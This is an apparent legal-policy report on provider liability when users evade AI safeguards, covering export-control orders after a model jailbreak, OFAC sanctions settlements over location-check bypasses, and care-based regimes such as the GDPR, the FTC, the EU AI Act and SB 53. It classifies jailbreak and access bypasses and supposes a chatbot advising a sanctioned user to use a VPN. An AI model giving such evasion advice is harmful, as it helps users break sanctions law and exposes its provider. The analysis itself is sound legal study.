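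Harvard Law Review notes that the regulation names certain countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Just Security found the order's breadth unprecedented, since earlier "is informed" letters had concerned dealings with particular counterparties. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending laws about transferring technology to merely using it.

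Lutnick's position has some support. The regulation covers listed countries' military-intelligence agencies wherever they are, and a Russian officer can open an account in Denmark under a Danish name. If Anthropic could not tell the officer from a real Dane, every foreign account carried some risk. But nearly every useful American product carries the same risk. If a possible impostor were enough, BIS could require a license for any sale to any foreigner, and the word "specific" would have no effect.

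More fundamentally, § 744.22 lets BIS require a license for an export of an item subject to the EAR, but it does not let BIS make something an export by sending a letter. If remote use is not an export, the regulation gives Commerce no power over it, no matter how great the risk.

Lutnick's other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It expressly allows Commerce to impose interim controls by informing a person that a license is required. But the text, which FindLaw reproduces, limits these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)." In that subsection, the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires a process that involves several departments, considers how well controls would work, and includes a period for public comment. Fable 5 had been public for only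 three days, too little time for Commerce to complete a comment period on it, so Commerce would need to point to an earlier identification of some broader technology that includes the model.

Rozenshtein partly defends the order. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face, and he thinks the government's real concern was dangerous answers, such as those that would help an adversary carry out cyberattacks. Those answers might legally count as technology. If so, the case for a complete ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked. A provider with reliable filters would export no controlled answers, and the government would have little reason to stop foreigners from using the model. If the filters let some controlled answers through, the government could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution.

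This is a respectable argument for the government, and the only one that gives the jailbreak itself any legal importance. Harvard Law Review objects that answers nobody has requested do not yet exist, and that potential access is not a release. That objection seems too strong, since every license requirement concerns exports that have not happened yet. The essay's other objection is harder to rebut. Lutnick did not use this argument; he imposed the requirement on the models by name, without mentioning individual answers or identifying any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

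A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, might have settled this question, but it ended without a ruling, so the question remains open for the next provider that receives such a letter. The company sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order and signaling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials," which the emergency-powers statute protects. The suit would have been hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has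 to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

### What the provider must have known

If the provider did export something, its ignorance is usually no defense to a civil penalty. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that Commerce could impose civil penalties under the export statute of the time without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. Congress replaced that statute in 2018, but willfulness still matters only for crimes, not for ordinary civil violations. In slides for cloud companies, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) warned that an "unknowing and unintentional" transmission of controlled technology abroad is still an export.

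The provider would therefore be in violation for the carbon-fiber answer even if it had trained the model to refuse and closed the account within the hour. Those efforts could reduce the penalty.

Prosecutors have to prove much more, because a crime under the 2018 Act requires a willful violation, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A provider fooled by a jailbreak has not committed a crime, but an executive might have if they learned that a customer was extracting controlled technology, understood that this was illegal and kept the account open for the revenue.

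Knowledge matters in civil cases too, but only under certain rules. Some controls depend on what the buyer intends to do, which a seller often cannot see. Catch-all controls therefore tend to apply only to a seller with "knowledge." Under the general prohibition in § 744.22, for example, a company without a letter from BIS needs a license only if it knows that the item is meant for military intelligence in one of the listed countries.

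A letter removes that protection, because the part of § 744.22 that covers companies "informed by BIS" has no knowledge requirement. A company that receives a valid letter is strictly liable from the day it arrives. This helps explain why Anthropic shut out everyone in June. If the letter was valid, access by a single foreigner would have been a violation, even if the company honestly believed he was American.

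A provider can also violate the EAR without exporting anything, because § 744.6 separately limits the support, including services, that Americans may give to certain foreign programs. BIS told the cloud company in 2009 that its service would need a license if the company knew it would directly assist the making of chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or of missiles in certain countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended the rule to support for certain foreign military-intelligence users. So a provider that knowingly lets one of those users use its model cannot defend itself by arguing that remote use is not an export.

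Whether a company "knows" something depends partly on how it treats warnings. Under BIS's know-your-customer guidance, an exporter that sees a "red flag" has to make inquiries and then reconsider the whole transaction in light of what it learns. If the suspicion remains, the company should refrain from the deal or take the matter to BIS. What an employee knows can count as what the company knows.

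The guidance also warns companies not to blind themselves, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about how they will use a product. Suppose a provider notices that an account registered to a Toronto design studio is used only during Beijing office hours, mostly to ask about radar. That pattern is a red flag, and if a manager replies "let's not look into this one," the deliberate avoidance probably counts as knowledge.

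The duty to inquire covers only suspicious facts that reach the company. A provider that never built a system for noticing odd patterns of use will therefore see few red flags, and it is in a better position than one that built the system and switched it off. This result is uncomfortable because the monitoring that catches bypasses also gives the provider knowledge of them. Under a knowledge standard, a provider that monitors closely but reacts slowly can be worse off than one that barely monitors.

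### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS has since written a rule about remote access to chips, but not to AI models. It took effect on November 19, 2026. Before that, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent time on them in another country. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on shipping the chips.

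The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a company needs a license to export advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same rule applies if the ultimate parent of the data center's customer is headquartered in one of those places. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who indirectly owns them.

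Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. BIS adds together data centers that are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several sites.

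The requirement continues after the sale. If, a year after the chips arrive, a foreign data center begins to supply that much computing power to a Chinese company, it may need a license then. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

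Unlike under strict liability, a customer's false identity can protect the exporter here. Say a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, hides the ownership behind two nominees and rents a thousand H100s. A chip exporter that asked sensible questions and got convincing false answers lacks knowledge and probably has not violated § 744.24. If the customer had no employees, no products and a director who also worked for the Chinese parent, BIS could argue that the exporter knew. Although a violation depends on knowledge, BIS says exporters must also do due diligence. Diligence that finds nothing does not create a formal safe harbor.

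The rule has little direct effect on an AI provider whose model runs in the United States. The license requirement still applies to moving chips to or within foreign countries, and chatting with a model on an American server doesn't move any chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but doesn't overturn it.

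This fits badly with the theory behind the June order. If remote use were already an export, BIS could have regulated it directly, but it attached the new requirement to the chips. This is limited evidence, because controlling the chips also gives BIS influence over foreign data centers that it might not otherwise reach. Still, five months after Commerce had treated two AI models as dangerous exports, BIS used the same rule to formally remove 4E091, the entry for model weights and the only one on the control list written for such models.

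The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein says the House passed it because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The bill does not seem to have become law by the time of the November rule, since Wiley's lawyers still described BIS's cloud opinions as the position that the rule had narrowed. The House vote is weak evidence of what the older law means, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has. But if the bill became law, a provider might no longer be able to defend itself by saying that a hidden foreign user had received only answers, at least where the model was itself a controlled item.

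### Four bypasses compared

In the earlier forged-passport example, the law simply banned a kind of help to people in one country. The EAR is more specific, and whether a bypass violates it depends heavily on what the user obtained.

Someone in China who hides his location to get help with a cover letter breaks the provider's rules but probably doesn't cause an export violation. The same is true of a foreign intelligence officer in Boston who signs up as an American, unless the provider has reason to know who he is. In both cases, the provider's position would change if BIS had sent it a valid letter covering use of the model.

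Resale makes it harder to say who is responsible. A customer with a legitimate account may sell access to strangers overseas by sharing a password or relaying their prompts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person who causes a release of technology by handing over "access information" needs the same authorization as for exporting that technology. This rule would cover a reseller whose password opens a folder of controlled designs, but probably not one whose password opens only a chatbot, because using the chatbot reveals no technology about the model. If the buyers obtain controlled answers, the reseller has passed them on, but the provider's server may have sent them abroad first.

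The table applies when BIS has not sent the provider a letter and the provider's servers are in the United States. It covers only the EAR. Under sanctions law, the first three bypasses can be violations even when nothing has been exported.

| Bypass | Is there an export? | Who made it? | What must the provider have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden location:** a user in China appears to be in Canada and asks ordinary questions | Probably not | Nobody | For a violation without an export: that its service would support a forbidden weapons program or military-intelligence user |
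| **False identity:** a foreign intelligence officer in Boston poses as an American | Probably not, unless the provider reveals controlled technology or source code | The provider, if it reveals any | Who the user was, or a high probability of it, under the military-intelligence rules; nothing, if it released technology that needs a license for the user's country |
| **Resold account:** an approved customer sells access to strangers abroad | Probably not for use of the model; yes if controlled answers go abroad | The reseller for what it passes on; possibly the provider for what its servers send abroad | Nothing for its own exports of technology that needs a license; under end-use rules, the forbidden use or user behind the account |
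| **Jailbreak yielding controlled information:** a user abroad obtains unpublished technology that needs a license | Yes | Probably the provider, though it could cite the 2009 opinion | Nothing for a civil penalty; a crime requires willfulness |

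## How have sanctions regulators treated online services whose users got around location checks?

US sanctions law is the nearest precedent for holding a provider responsible when barred users gain access. During the 2010s and early 2020s, people in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea used American brokerages, cryptocurrency services and software that the law forbade companies to supply to them. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) later made some of those companies pay. Civil liability is strict, but the amount a company paid depended heavily on how careless it had been.

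None of these companies was penalized over an AI model, but an AI provider that blocks access from a country relies on much the same controls as an online broker. The settlements are therefore a fair guide to how OFAC would treat a bypassed access control, though a much poorer guide to jailbreaks.

### How OFAC sets a penalty

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (31 C.F.R. Part 501, Appendix A) cover "apparent violations," meaning conduct that broke or may have broken the rules. All the companies discussed here settled, so no judge reviewed OFAC's reasoning.

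OFAC sets the base penalty according to whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. It judges egregiousness mainly by four of its "general factors": whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, whether it was aware of the conduct, how much the conduct harmed the aims of the sanctions, and what kind of company it is. The first two count most, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. Other factors, such as whether the company fixed the problem and cooperated, matter mainly when OFAC adjusts the penalty up or down from the base.

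Suppose 1,000 people in a barred country each pay an AI provider $20 a month for a year. That makes 12,000 payments worth $240,000. If each payment is one violation and the maximum penalty per violation is $377,700 (the January 2025 figure), the base penalties are as follows.

| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Half the value of the transactions: $120,000 | A "schedule amount" for each transaction: $12 million |
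| **Egregious** | Half the statutory maximum: about $2.3 billion | The statutory maximum: about $4.5 billion |

The schedule amount is $1,000 for any transaction worth less than $1,000, and it rises in steps for larger ones. A $20 payment therefore counts as $1,000 if the company does not disclose it and as $10 if it does. OFAC promises to cut the penalty by at least half for disclosure, but for a service that sells cheap subscriptions, the cut in an ordinary case is closer to 99 percent.

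It is unclear whether OFAC would count each payment, each account or each prompt as a violation. The choice hardly matters if the provider discloses an ordinary case, because the base penalty is then half the total transaction value, however many violations are counted. But if the provider doesn't disclose, counting prompts instead of payments could multiply the base penalty many times over.

The base penalty in a disclosed case is also less than the provider earned from the barred users. For brokers it can be far more than they earned, because the value of a trade is much larger than the fee. The broker TradeStation earned under $2,000 from trades worth $4.4 million, and its base penalty was $2.2 million. An AI provider's "transaction value" would be roughly its revenue from those users, so in an ordinary disclosed case the fine alone would be a weak reason to spend heavily on access controls.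 The cost of the investigation and repairs might be a stronger reason.

### Six settlements

| Company and year | Apparent violations | Statutory maximum | Paid | Disclosed? | Information it held | Did users hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, 2020 | 183 | $53 million | $98,830 | No | IP addresses, logged for security | No sign of technical disguise |
| Kraken, 2022 | 826 | $272 million | $362,159 | Yes | IP addresses during trading | They opened accounts elsewhere, then traded from Iran |
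| Microsoft, 2023 | 1,339 | $405 million | $2.98 million | Yes | Names, addresses and tax numbers in separate databases | Sometimes, behind resellers or a pseudonym |
| Binance, 2023 | 1,667,153 | $592 billion | $969 million | No | Identity documents, phone numbers, IP addresses | Some could, and the company encouraged it |
| Interactive Brokers, 2025 | 12,367 | $5.2 billion | $11.8 million | Yes | IP addresses | Most gave a residence elsewhere |
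| TradeStation, 2026 | 481 | Not stated; roughly $180 million at $377,700 each | $1.1 million | Yes | IP addresses linked to trades | No sign of it |

When OFAC stated a maximum penalty, the company always paid less than 1% of it. Binance, which behaved worst, paid a slightly smaller share of its maximum than BitGo did, so the maximum is almost useless for predicting what a company will pay.

Comparing the penalties with the value of the transactions is more informative. The four companies in the table that disclosed their violations paid between about a tenth and a quarter of that value. Of those that did not disclose, BitGo paid almost eleven times the value and Binance about 1.4 times. ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, also did not disclose but paid only 6%, and OFAC (2025) took into account that it had closed and had little money left. These figures don't prove that disclosure caused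 the difference, since a company with a decent compliance team is more likely both to find its violations and to deserve leniency.

The companies that settled with OFAC mostly seem to have ignored information they already had or helped users evade the rules. Strict liability also allows OFAC to penalize companies whose users deceived them despite good controls, but it seldom seems to do so. This pattern leaves out an important group of cases.

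### Ignoring information the company already had

BitGo provided online wallets for digital currency. Until April 2018, a user could open one with just a name and an email address. After that, BitGo asked users what country they were in and generally relied on their answers. It also logged their IP addresses, which show roughly where a connection comes from, but used them only to protect accounts from intruders. OFAC (2020) concluded that the addresses gave BitGo "reason to know" that some users were in sanctioned places. Those users made 183 transactions worth $9,127.79 in total. If BitGo had disclosed them, its base penalty would have been about $4,600 instead of $183,000.

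The forged-passport example left open whether a company "knows" what its computers have recorded but no employee has read. For sanctions penalties, OFAC treats the company as at least having reason to know it, even if the company collected the data for another purpose, as BitGo did.

Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, had better controls. It screened customers daily against sanctions lists and checked their IP addresses when they signed up. But it did not check the addresses again when they traded, so people who had opened accounts outside Iran could trade from there. OFAC (2022) treated this as a failure of due care. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note on the case, *Crypto Exchange Agrees to Pay More Than $362,000*, calls the penalties significant given the screening Kraken already had. That is a reasonable complaint, but Kraken had the Iranian addresses in its own data, and nobody had deceived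 it about where the trades came from.

Some users did not try to hide their location. At CoinList, another exchange, 89 customers gave addresses in Crimea when they opened their accounts. Nearly all of them had selected "Russia" as their country, and the screening software did not recognize the Crimean addresses. CoinList paid $1.2 million, according to OFAC (2023). Poloniex began screening new customers in 2015 but generally let existing ones continue, including people who had given home addresses in sanctioned places. It paid $7.6 million, according to OFAC (2023). Email addresses can also indicate a user's location. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Enforcement Action Again Highlights the Importance of IP Address Blocking* (2022) describes a settlement in which Tango Card, a distributor of digital gift cards, paid $116,048 for transactions linked to sanctioned places by IP or email address.

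Some evidence suggests that earlier care reduces the penalty. BitPay, which processes digital-currency payments for merchants, settled seven weeks after BitGo. Both were small companies with clean records, neither had disclosed its violations, and OFAC judged neither case egregious. BitPay had screened its merchants since 2013 but had not properly checked the location data it received about their customers. OFAC (2021) listed the existing controls in BitPay's favor and set the penalty 78% below the base, while BitGo, which had almost no such controls, got a reduction of just under half. Two cases are too few to show how much earlier care usually reduces a penalty.

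### Controls that broke

TradeStation had two layers of location blocking, and both failed without anyone noticing (OFAC, 2026). The company had not ignored a known problem or helped anyone evade the blocks. Similar accidents could disable an AI provider's safeguards.

After TradeStation introduced new software for its mobile app in 2018, the second layer of blocking checked the IP address of the company's own American server instead of the user's, so every mobile user appeared to be in the United States. The first layer, a firewall, still worked until June 21, 2021, when an employee turned it off to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. It stayed off for almost a year.

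TradeStation might have noticed sooner, because an outside service sent its compliance staff a daily notice of blocked attempts. In September 2021 an employee let the subscription lapse, and for more than eight months nobody acted on the missing notices. The company also had a tool that simulated logins from sanctioned countries, but internet and cloud providers were blocking the simulated logins before they reached TradeStation. The company dropped the tool in November 2021 and did not replace it.

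OFAC said TradeStation had failed to show even "a minimal degree of caution or care." The company had bought two layers of protection, but OFAC had sent it a cautionary letter about its location blocking earlier in 2021. After that warning, it should at least have tested whether the blocking worked.

Interactive Brokers also had a software bug, and its blocking list left out Crimea until May 2019 and the Crimean city of Sevastopol until June 2021. More than 200 customers in sanctioned places made nearly 12,000 transactions. Most of them had given the company information showing that they lived elsewhere, which would help an exporter under a knowledge standard. But their IP addresses pointed to Iran, Cuba, Syria or Crimea, and OFAC (2025) treated the company as having had reason to know where they were.

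The company also mishandled alerts. Its software flagged one customer as a possible match to the sanctions list, and staff wrongly dismissed the match. In June 2019 the software flagged another customer, but the company processed transfers for him about six and thirteen days later because it had too few people reviewing alerts. Regulators are unlikely to excuse a similar delay by an AI provider whose monitoring flags a conversation but whose staff don't read it until the following week.

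Interactive Brokers found most of these problems through a review it started itself. It reported spending over $10 million on repairs, nearly as much as the penalty.

### Helping users hide

Binance, registered in the Cayman Islands, matched buyers with sellers by price and time alone. When it matched an American with someone in Iran, it caused the American to break US sanctions. OFAC (2023) quotes internal messages showing that senior managers knew this could happen. They wanted to keep their American traders, and in 2019 the chief executive discussed a notice that would steer users toward virtual private networks (VPNs) "without explicitly stating it." Binance also let people trade from sanctioned countries if they had submitted identity documents from somewhere else.

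The case was egregious and Binance had not disclosed it, so the base penalty was the full $592 billion. OFAC reduced that by more than 99.8%, partly because Binance's operating income from the forbidden trades was only in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. When the base penalty is more than any company could pay, the outcome depends almost entirely on negotiation.

The case against Exodus, which makes wallet software, shows how much fault can raise a penalty. Its support staff answered 254 requests from users who said they were in Iran. In 12 cases, staff explained that exchanges were blocking Iranians because of US law and then recommended a VPN anyway. OFAC (2025) found those 12 cases egregious and set their base penalty at $4.5 million, or $377,700 each, which was 95% of the total base penalty. The other 242 cases added $242,000, or $1,000 each. Exodus eventually paid $3.1 million.

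Exodus did not hold its users' money or run the exchanges. *OFAC Exodus Settlement*, by the consulting firm K2 Integrity, concludes that other American companies that supply only software or infrastructure could also face enforcement. An AI provider faces the added risk that its own chatbot might advise a user in Iran to use a VPN. OFAC said in the Binance case that it is no defense that an "autonomous" system carried out the forbidden activity, so the provider would probably be liable. It is harder to say whether the chatbot's advice would make the case egregious, because willfulness normally depends on what people at the company knew.

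### Was any company simply deceived?

The case closest to a bypassed location check involved Microsoft, which sold software in Russia through resellers that did not always tell it who the final customer was. When Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of a sanctioned Russian company, some employees of Microsoft Russia used a pseudonym to arrange the orders anyway. OFAC (2023) found no evidence that American managers had known about the violations, yet Microsoft paid almost $3 million.

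This is only a partial counterexample, because some of the people who deceived Microsoft were its own employees, and its screening was weak for reasons unrelated to deception. Microsoft did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held across its databases, and it missed sanctioned parties whose names were in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. OFAC called these failures reckless disregard.

A small part of the Interactive Brokers case fits better. The company processed 18 trades, worth about $28,000, in the shares of a Chinese firm before it learned that a sanctioned organization owned at least half of it. The company therefore paid partly for something its records did not yet show. But those trades were only 18 of the 12,367 violations, and they had nothing to do with location.

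None of these settlements penalizes a company only because a user with convincing papers and a well-hidden connection got past working controls. The settlements fit fairly well with the idea that companies are penalized for ignoring information or helping users evade sanctions, if that idea also covers controls that failed because nobody tested them. Although liability is strict, OFAC sets the size of its penalties much as it would under a negligence standard.

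However, deceived companies may be missing from OFAC's penalties as much because OFAC can't detect those cases as because it chooses to forgive them. OFAC usually shows that a user was in Iran by pointing to an IP address or a home address in the company's own files, which also shows that the company could have prevented the violation. A user who disguised his location perfectly would leave no such record, so neither the company nor OFAC would know there was a violation to penalize.

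Leniency is also hard to observe because OFAC normally keeps its cautionary letters and decisions to take no action private. Corporate Compliance Insights counts 14 OFAC enforcement actions in 2025, but that includes only public ones. TradeStation's first letter became public only because the company failed again. Companies with good controls may regularly report a deceptive customer and receive a letter or nothing, which would fit the pattern, but nobody outside OFAC can count those cases.

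### Why a jailbreak is different

A location check tests a fact, such as whether a user is in Iran. A VPN hides that fact without changing it, so investigators who later obtain better data can identify and count the forbidden transactions, as they did at TradeStation, where they counted 481.

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests has to classify them by meaning, and often no later evidence settles whether it was right. An engineer who maintains a piece of code and a thief may ask for help finding its flaw in exactly the same words. Anthropic and the government looked at the same bypass of Fable 5 in June and disagreed about whether it had released anything dangerous. Before a regulator could count violations, it would need a definition of forbidden output precise enough for two examiners to reach the same number.

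AI safeguards are also harder to test than location checks. OFAC could reasonably expect TradeStation to simulate a login from Tehran and see whether the firewall stopped it. An AI provider can and should run a thousand known jailbreaks against its model, but passing that test is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop a wording nobody has tried. Repairs are less certain too, because a new classifier may stop one technique and leave others working, whereas turning a firewall back on repairs it completely.

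OFAC's idea of "reason to know" becomes much harsher when applied to jailbreaks. A provider that keeps its logs has the full text of every successful jailbreak. If holding the data is enough, as it was for BitGo, the provider has reason to know about all of them, and the test no longer separates careless companies from deceived ones. But software can look up an IP address in a table, while it has to interpret a disguised prompt, which the user worded to make that interpretation fail. A fairer test, close to a negligence standard, would be whether monitoring tools available at the time would have caught the conversation.

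Some failures of use safeguards still resemble the sanctions cases. A provider might disable a classifier during an update and forget to restore it, leave alerts unread, or employ support staff who teach customers how to phrase forbidden requests. A regulator could judge any of these without deciding what a prompt meant.

Stricter blocking also disrupts more lawful use at an AI provider than at a broker. A broker that refuses every connection from Iran mostly blocks people the law already bars, and loses very few customers it could lawfully serve. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards to stop Amazon's technique, the model also began to refuse more harmless coding requests. A penalty that leads an AI provider to block more could therefore fall largely on programmers doing lawful work.

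## Which laws already judge a provider by the care it took?

OFAC considers a company's care only when it sets the penalty. Under several other laws, a company that took enough care has not broken the law, even if someone got past its defenses. The best developed of these laws deal with stolen personal data, because judges and regulators have spent two decades working out when a break-in shows that a company took too little care.

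### The hacked tax agency

In July 2019 the Bulgarian press reported that hackers had broken into the national tax agency's computers and published data on more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because outsiders had done the hacking and she had not proved that the agency's security was poor. On appeal, Bulgaria's supreme administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance, which it gave in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023).

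The case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk," taking into account the state of the art and what the measures cost. Article 24 also requires an organization to be able to show that it complies.

The judges held that a successful attack is not enough to show that security was inadequate. They wrote that the GDPR "in no way purports to eliminate" the risk of a breach, and that a duty to demonstrate good security would make no sense if only perfect security counted.

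But the judges also rejected the Sofia court's approach to proof. They held that the organization has to prove that its security was appropriate. They reasoned that this would make organizations try harder to prevent breaches, and that if victims had to prove that the security was poor, their right to compensation would be worth very little.

A national court decides whether security was appropriate by identifying the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and checking whether the measures suited them. It must examine how the organization applied the measures and what effect they had, not only what it planned. An approved certificate counts as one "element" of the proof, so it is not a safe harbor, and an expert's report cannot automatically settle the matter. The organization also cannot escape liability just because criminals caused the damage.

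A break-in doesn't prove that a company violated the GDPR, but if the company is sued over the break-in, it has to prove that its defenses were good enough.

Few jailbreaks fall under the GDPR. It would cover one that tricked a model into revealing another customer's medical letter, but not one that produced exploit code for a hacker. Its rule about proof would still suit jailbreaks in general, because the provider holds the test results and the logs, and an outsider is unlikely to know which classifiers were running on a given day. Under that rule, the provider in the forged-passport example would have to produce the findings of its two months of outside testing and explain why its monitoring took nine days to flag the conversation.

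The drawback is that the company loses whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. Experts broadly agree on good practice for firewalls and passwords but agree much less on how hard a model should be to jailbreak, so a careful provider could lose simply because "appropriate" has no settled meaning.

The GDPR also separates the duty to report from fault. Article 33 requires an organization to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That duty applies even if the organization's security was excellent. But in *Deutsche Wohnen*, decided nine days before the Bulgarian case, the same court held that regulators may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement. Combining a no-fault reporting duty with fault-based fines addresses a weakness of a pure negligence standard,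 under which a careful provider could close the forger's account and tell no one.

### "Reasonable security" in the United States

The United States has no general data-security statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In 2014, after its fiftieth data-security settlement, the FTC said that it does not demand perfect security and that a breach does not by itself mean a company broke the law. The FTC has to prove its case, unlike regulators under the GDPR.

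A second break-in is much stronger evidence of inadequate care than a first. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment-card details from more than 600,000 customers. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the FTC's case proceed. The court described the unfairness test as a weighing of costs and benefits. It thought Wyndham should have realized, at least after the second attack, that a court might find its security inadequate.

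The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. A new technique that a researcher finds two days after a model's release is weak evidence that the provider was careless. But the provider needs a good explanation for not having blocked a prompt that still works six months after someone posted it on a forum.

Reasonableness works less well as an instruction for future conduct. In 2018, an appeals court in Atlanta threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory, LabMD, to set up a reasonable security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. A regulator that finds a provider's safeguards unreasonable would face the same problem when specifying adequate ones. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. The first time a provider's carelessness allows a bypass, it may therefore face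 little more than legal fees and years of audits.

Section 5 also covers deception. If a provider advertised a model as impossible to jailbreak, a single jailbreak would disprove the claim, and the FTC would not need to show that the provider's safeguards were worse than anyone else's.

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to the models themselves. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," and the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The article does not require the provider to prevent every jailbreak.

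A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Its list of possible safeguards includes filtering prompts and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, so it covers access controls as well as use safeguards. The code sets no threshold for robustness. A threshold would be hard to choose and would soon be out of date.

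The code gives a provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A jailbreak that hurt nobody would not usually count as a serious incident. But if it undermined the provider's reasons for calling the model's risks acceptable, the provider would have to revise the safety report it gives to the European Commission's AI Office.

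Until the EU adopts a formal technical standard, providers that sign the code may rely on it to show that they comply. The Commission must also consider their commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing does not make them immune, and only the formal standard will create a legal presumption that a provider complies.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the AI Act requires it to find that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently." A jailbreak is some evidence of a violation because it shows that a safeguard failed at least once, but the Commission must still show that the provider fell short of its duties and was at fault.

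### Promises a company makes to itself

Legislators in California and New York required each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, instead of defining an adequate safeguard themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise and that a legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work.

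The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it reviews its safeguards before release and has outsiders test them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks or its framework, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its framework.

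Being jailbroken is not on that list. If a company's framework promises to retest its classifiers after every update, the company breaks the law when an engineer skips a test, even if nobody exploits the gap. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a competitor broke the law if it promised only to "apply appropriate mitigations," even if users jailbreak its model daily.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. SB 53 limits the problem somewhat, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and customers and journalists can read it. But the law requires a company to describe its approach to each subject without setting a minimum standard for that approach. Ziosi lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still faces.

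The reporting duty is also narrow. A company generally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For misuse by a customer, the relevant category is harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. So if a jailbreak yields a working recipe for a nerve agent but nobody uses the recipe, the company doesn't have to report the jailbreak under this category.

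SB 53 has a further gap on hacking, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who jailbreaks a model and uses it as an assistant seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage he does. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 worried the federal government enough that it stopped the model's export, but the bypass would not have come close to being reportable under the California law.

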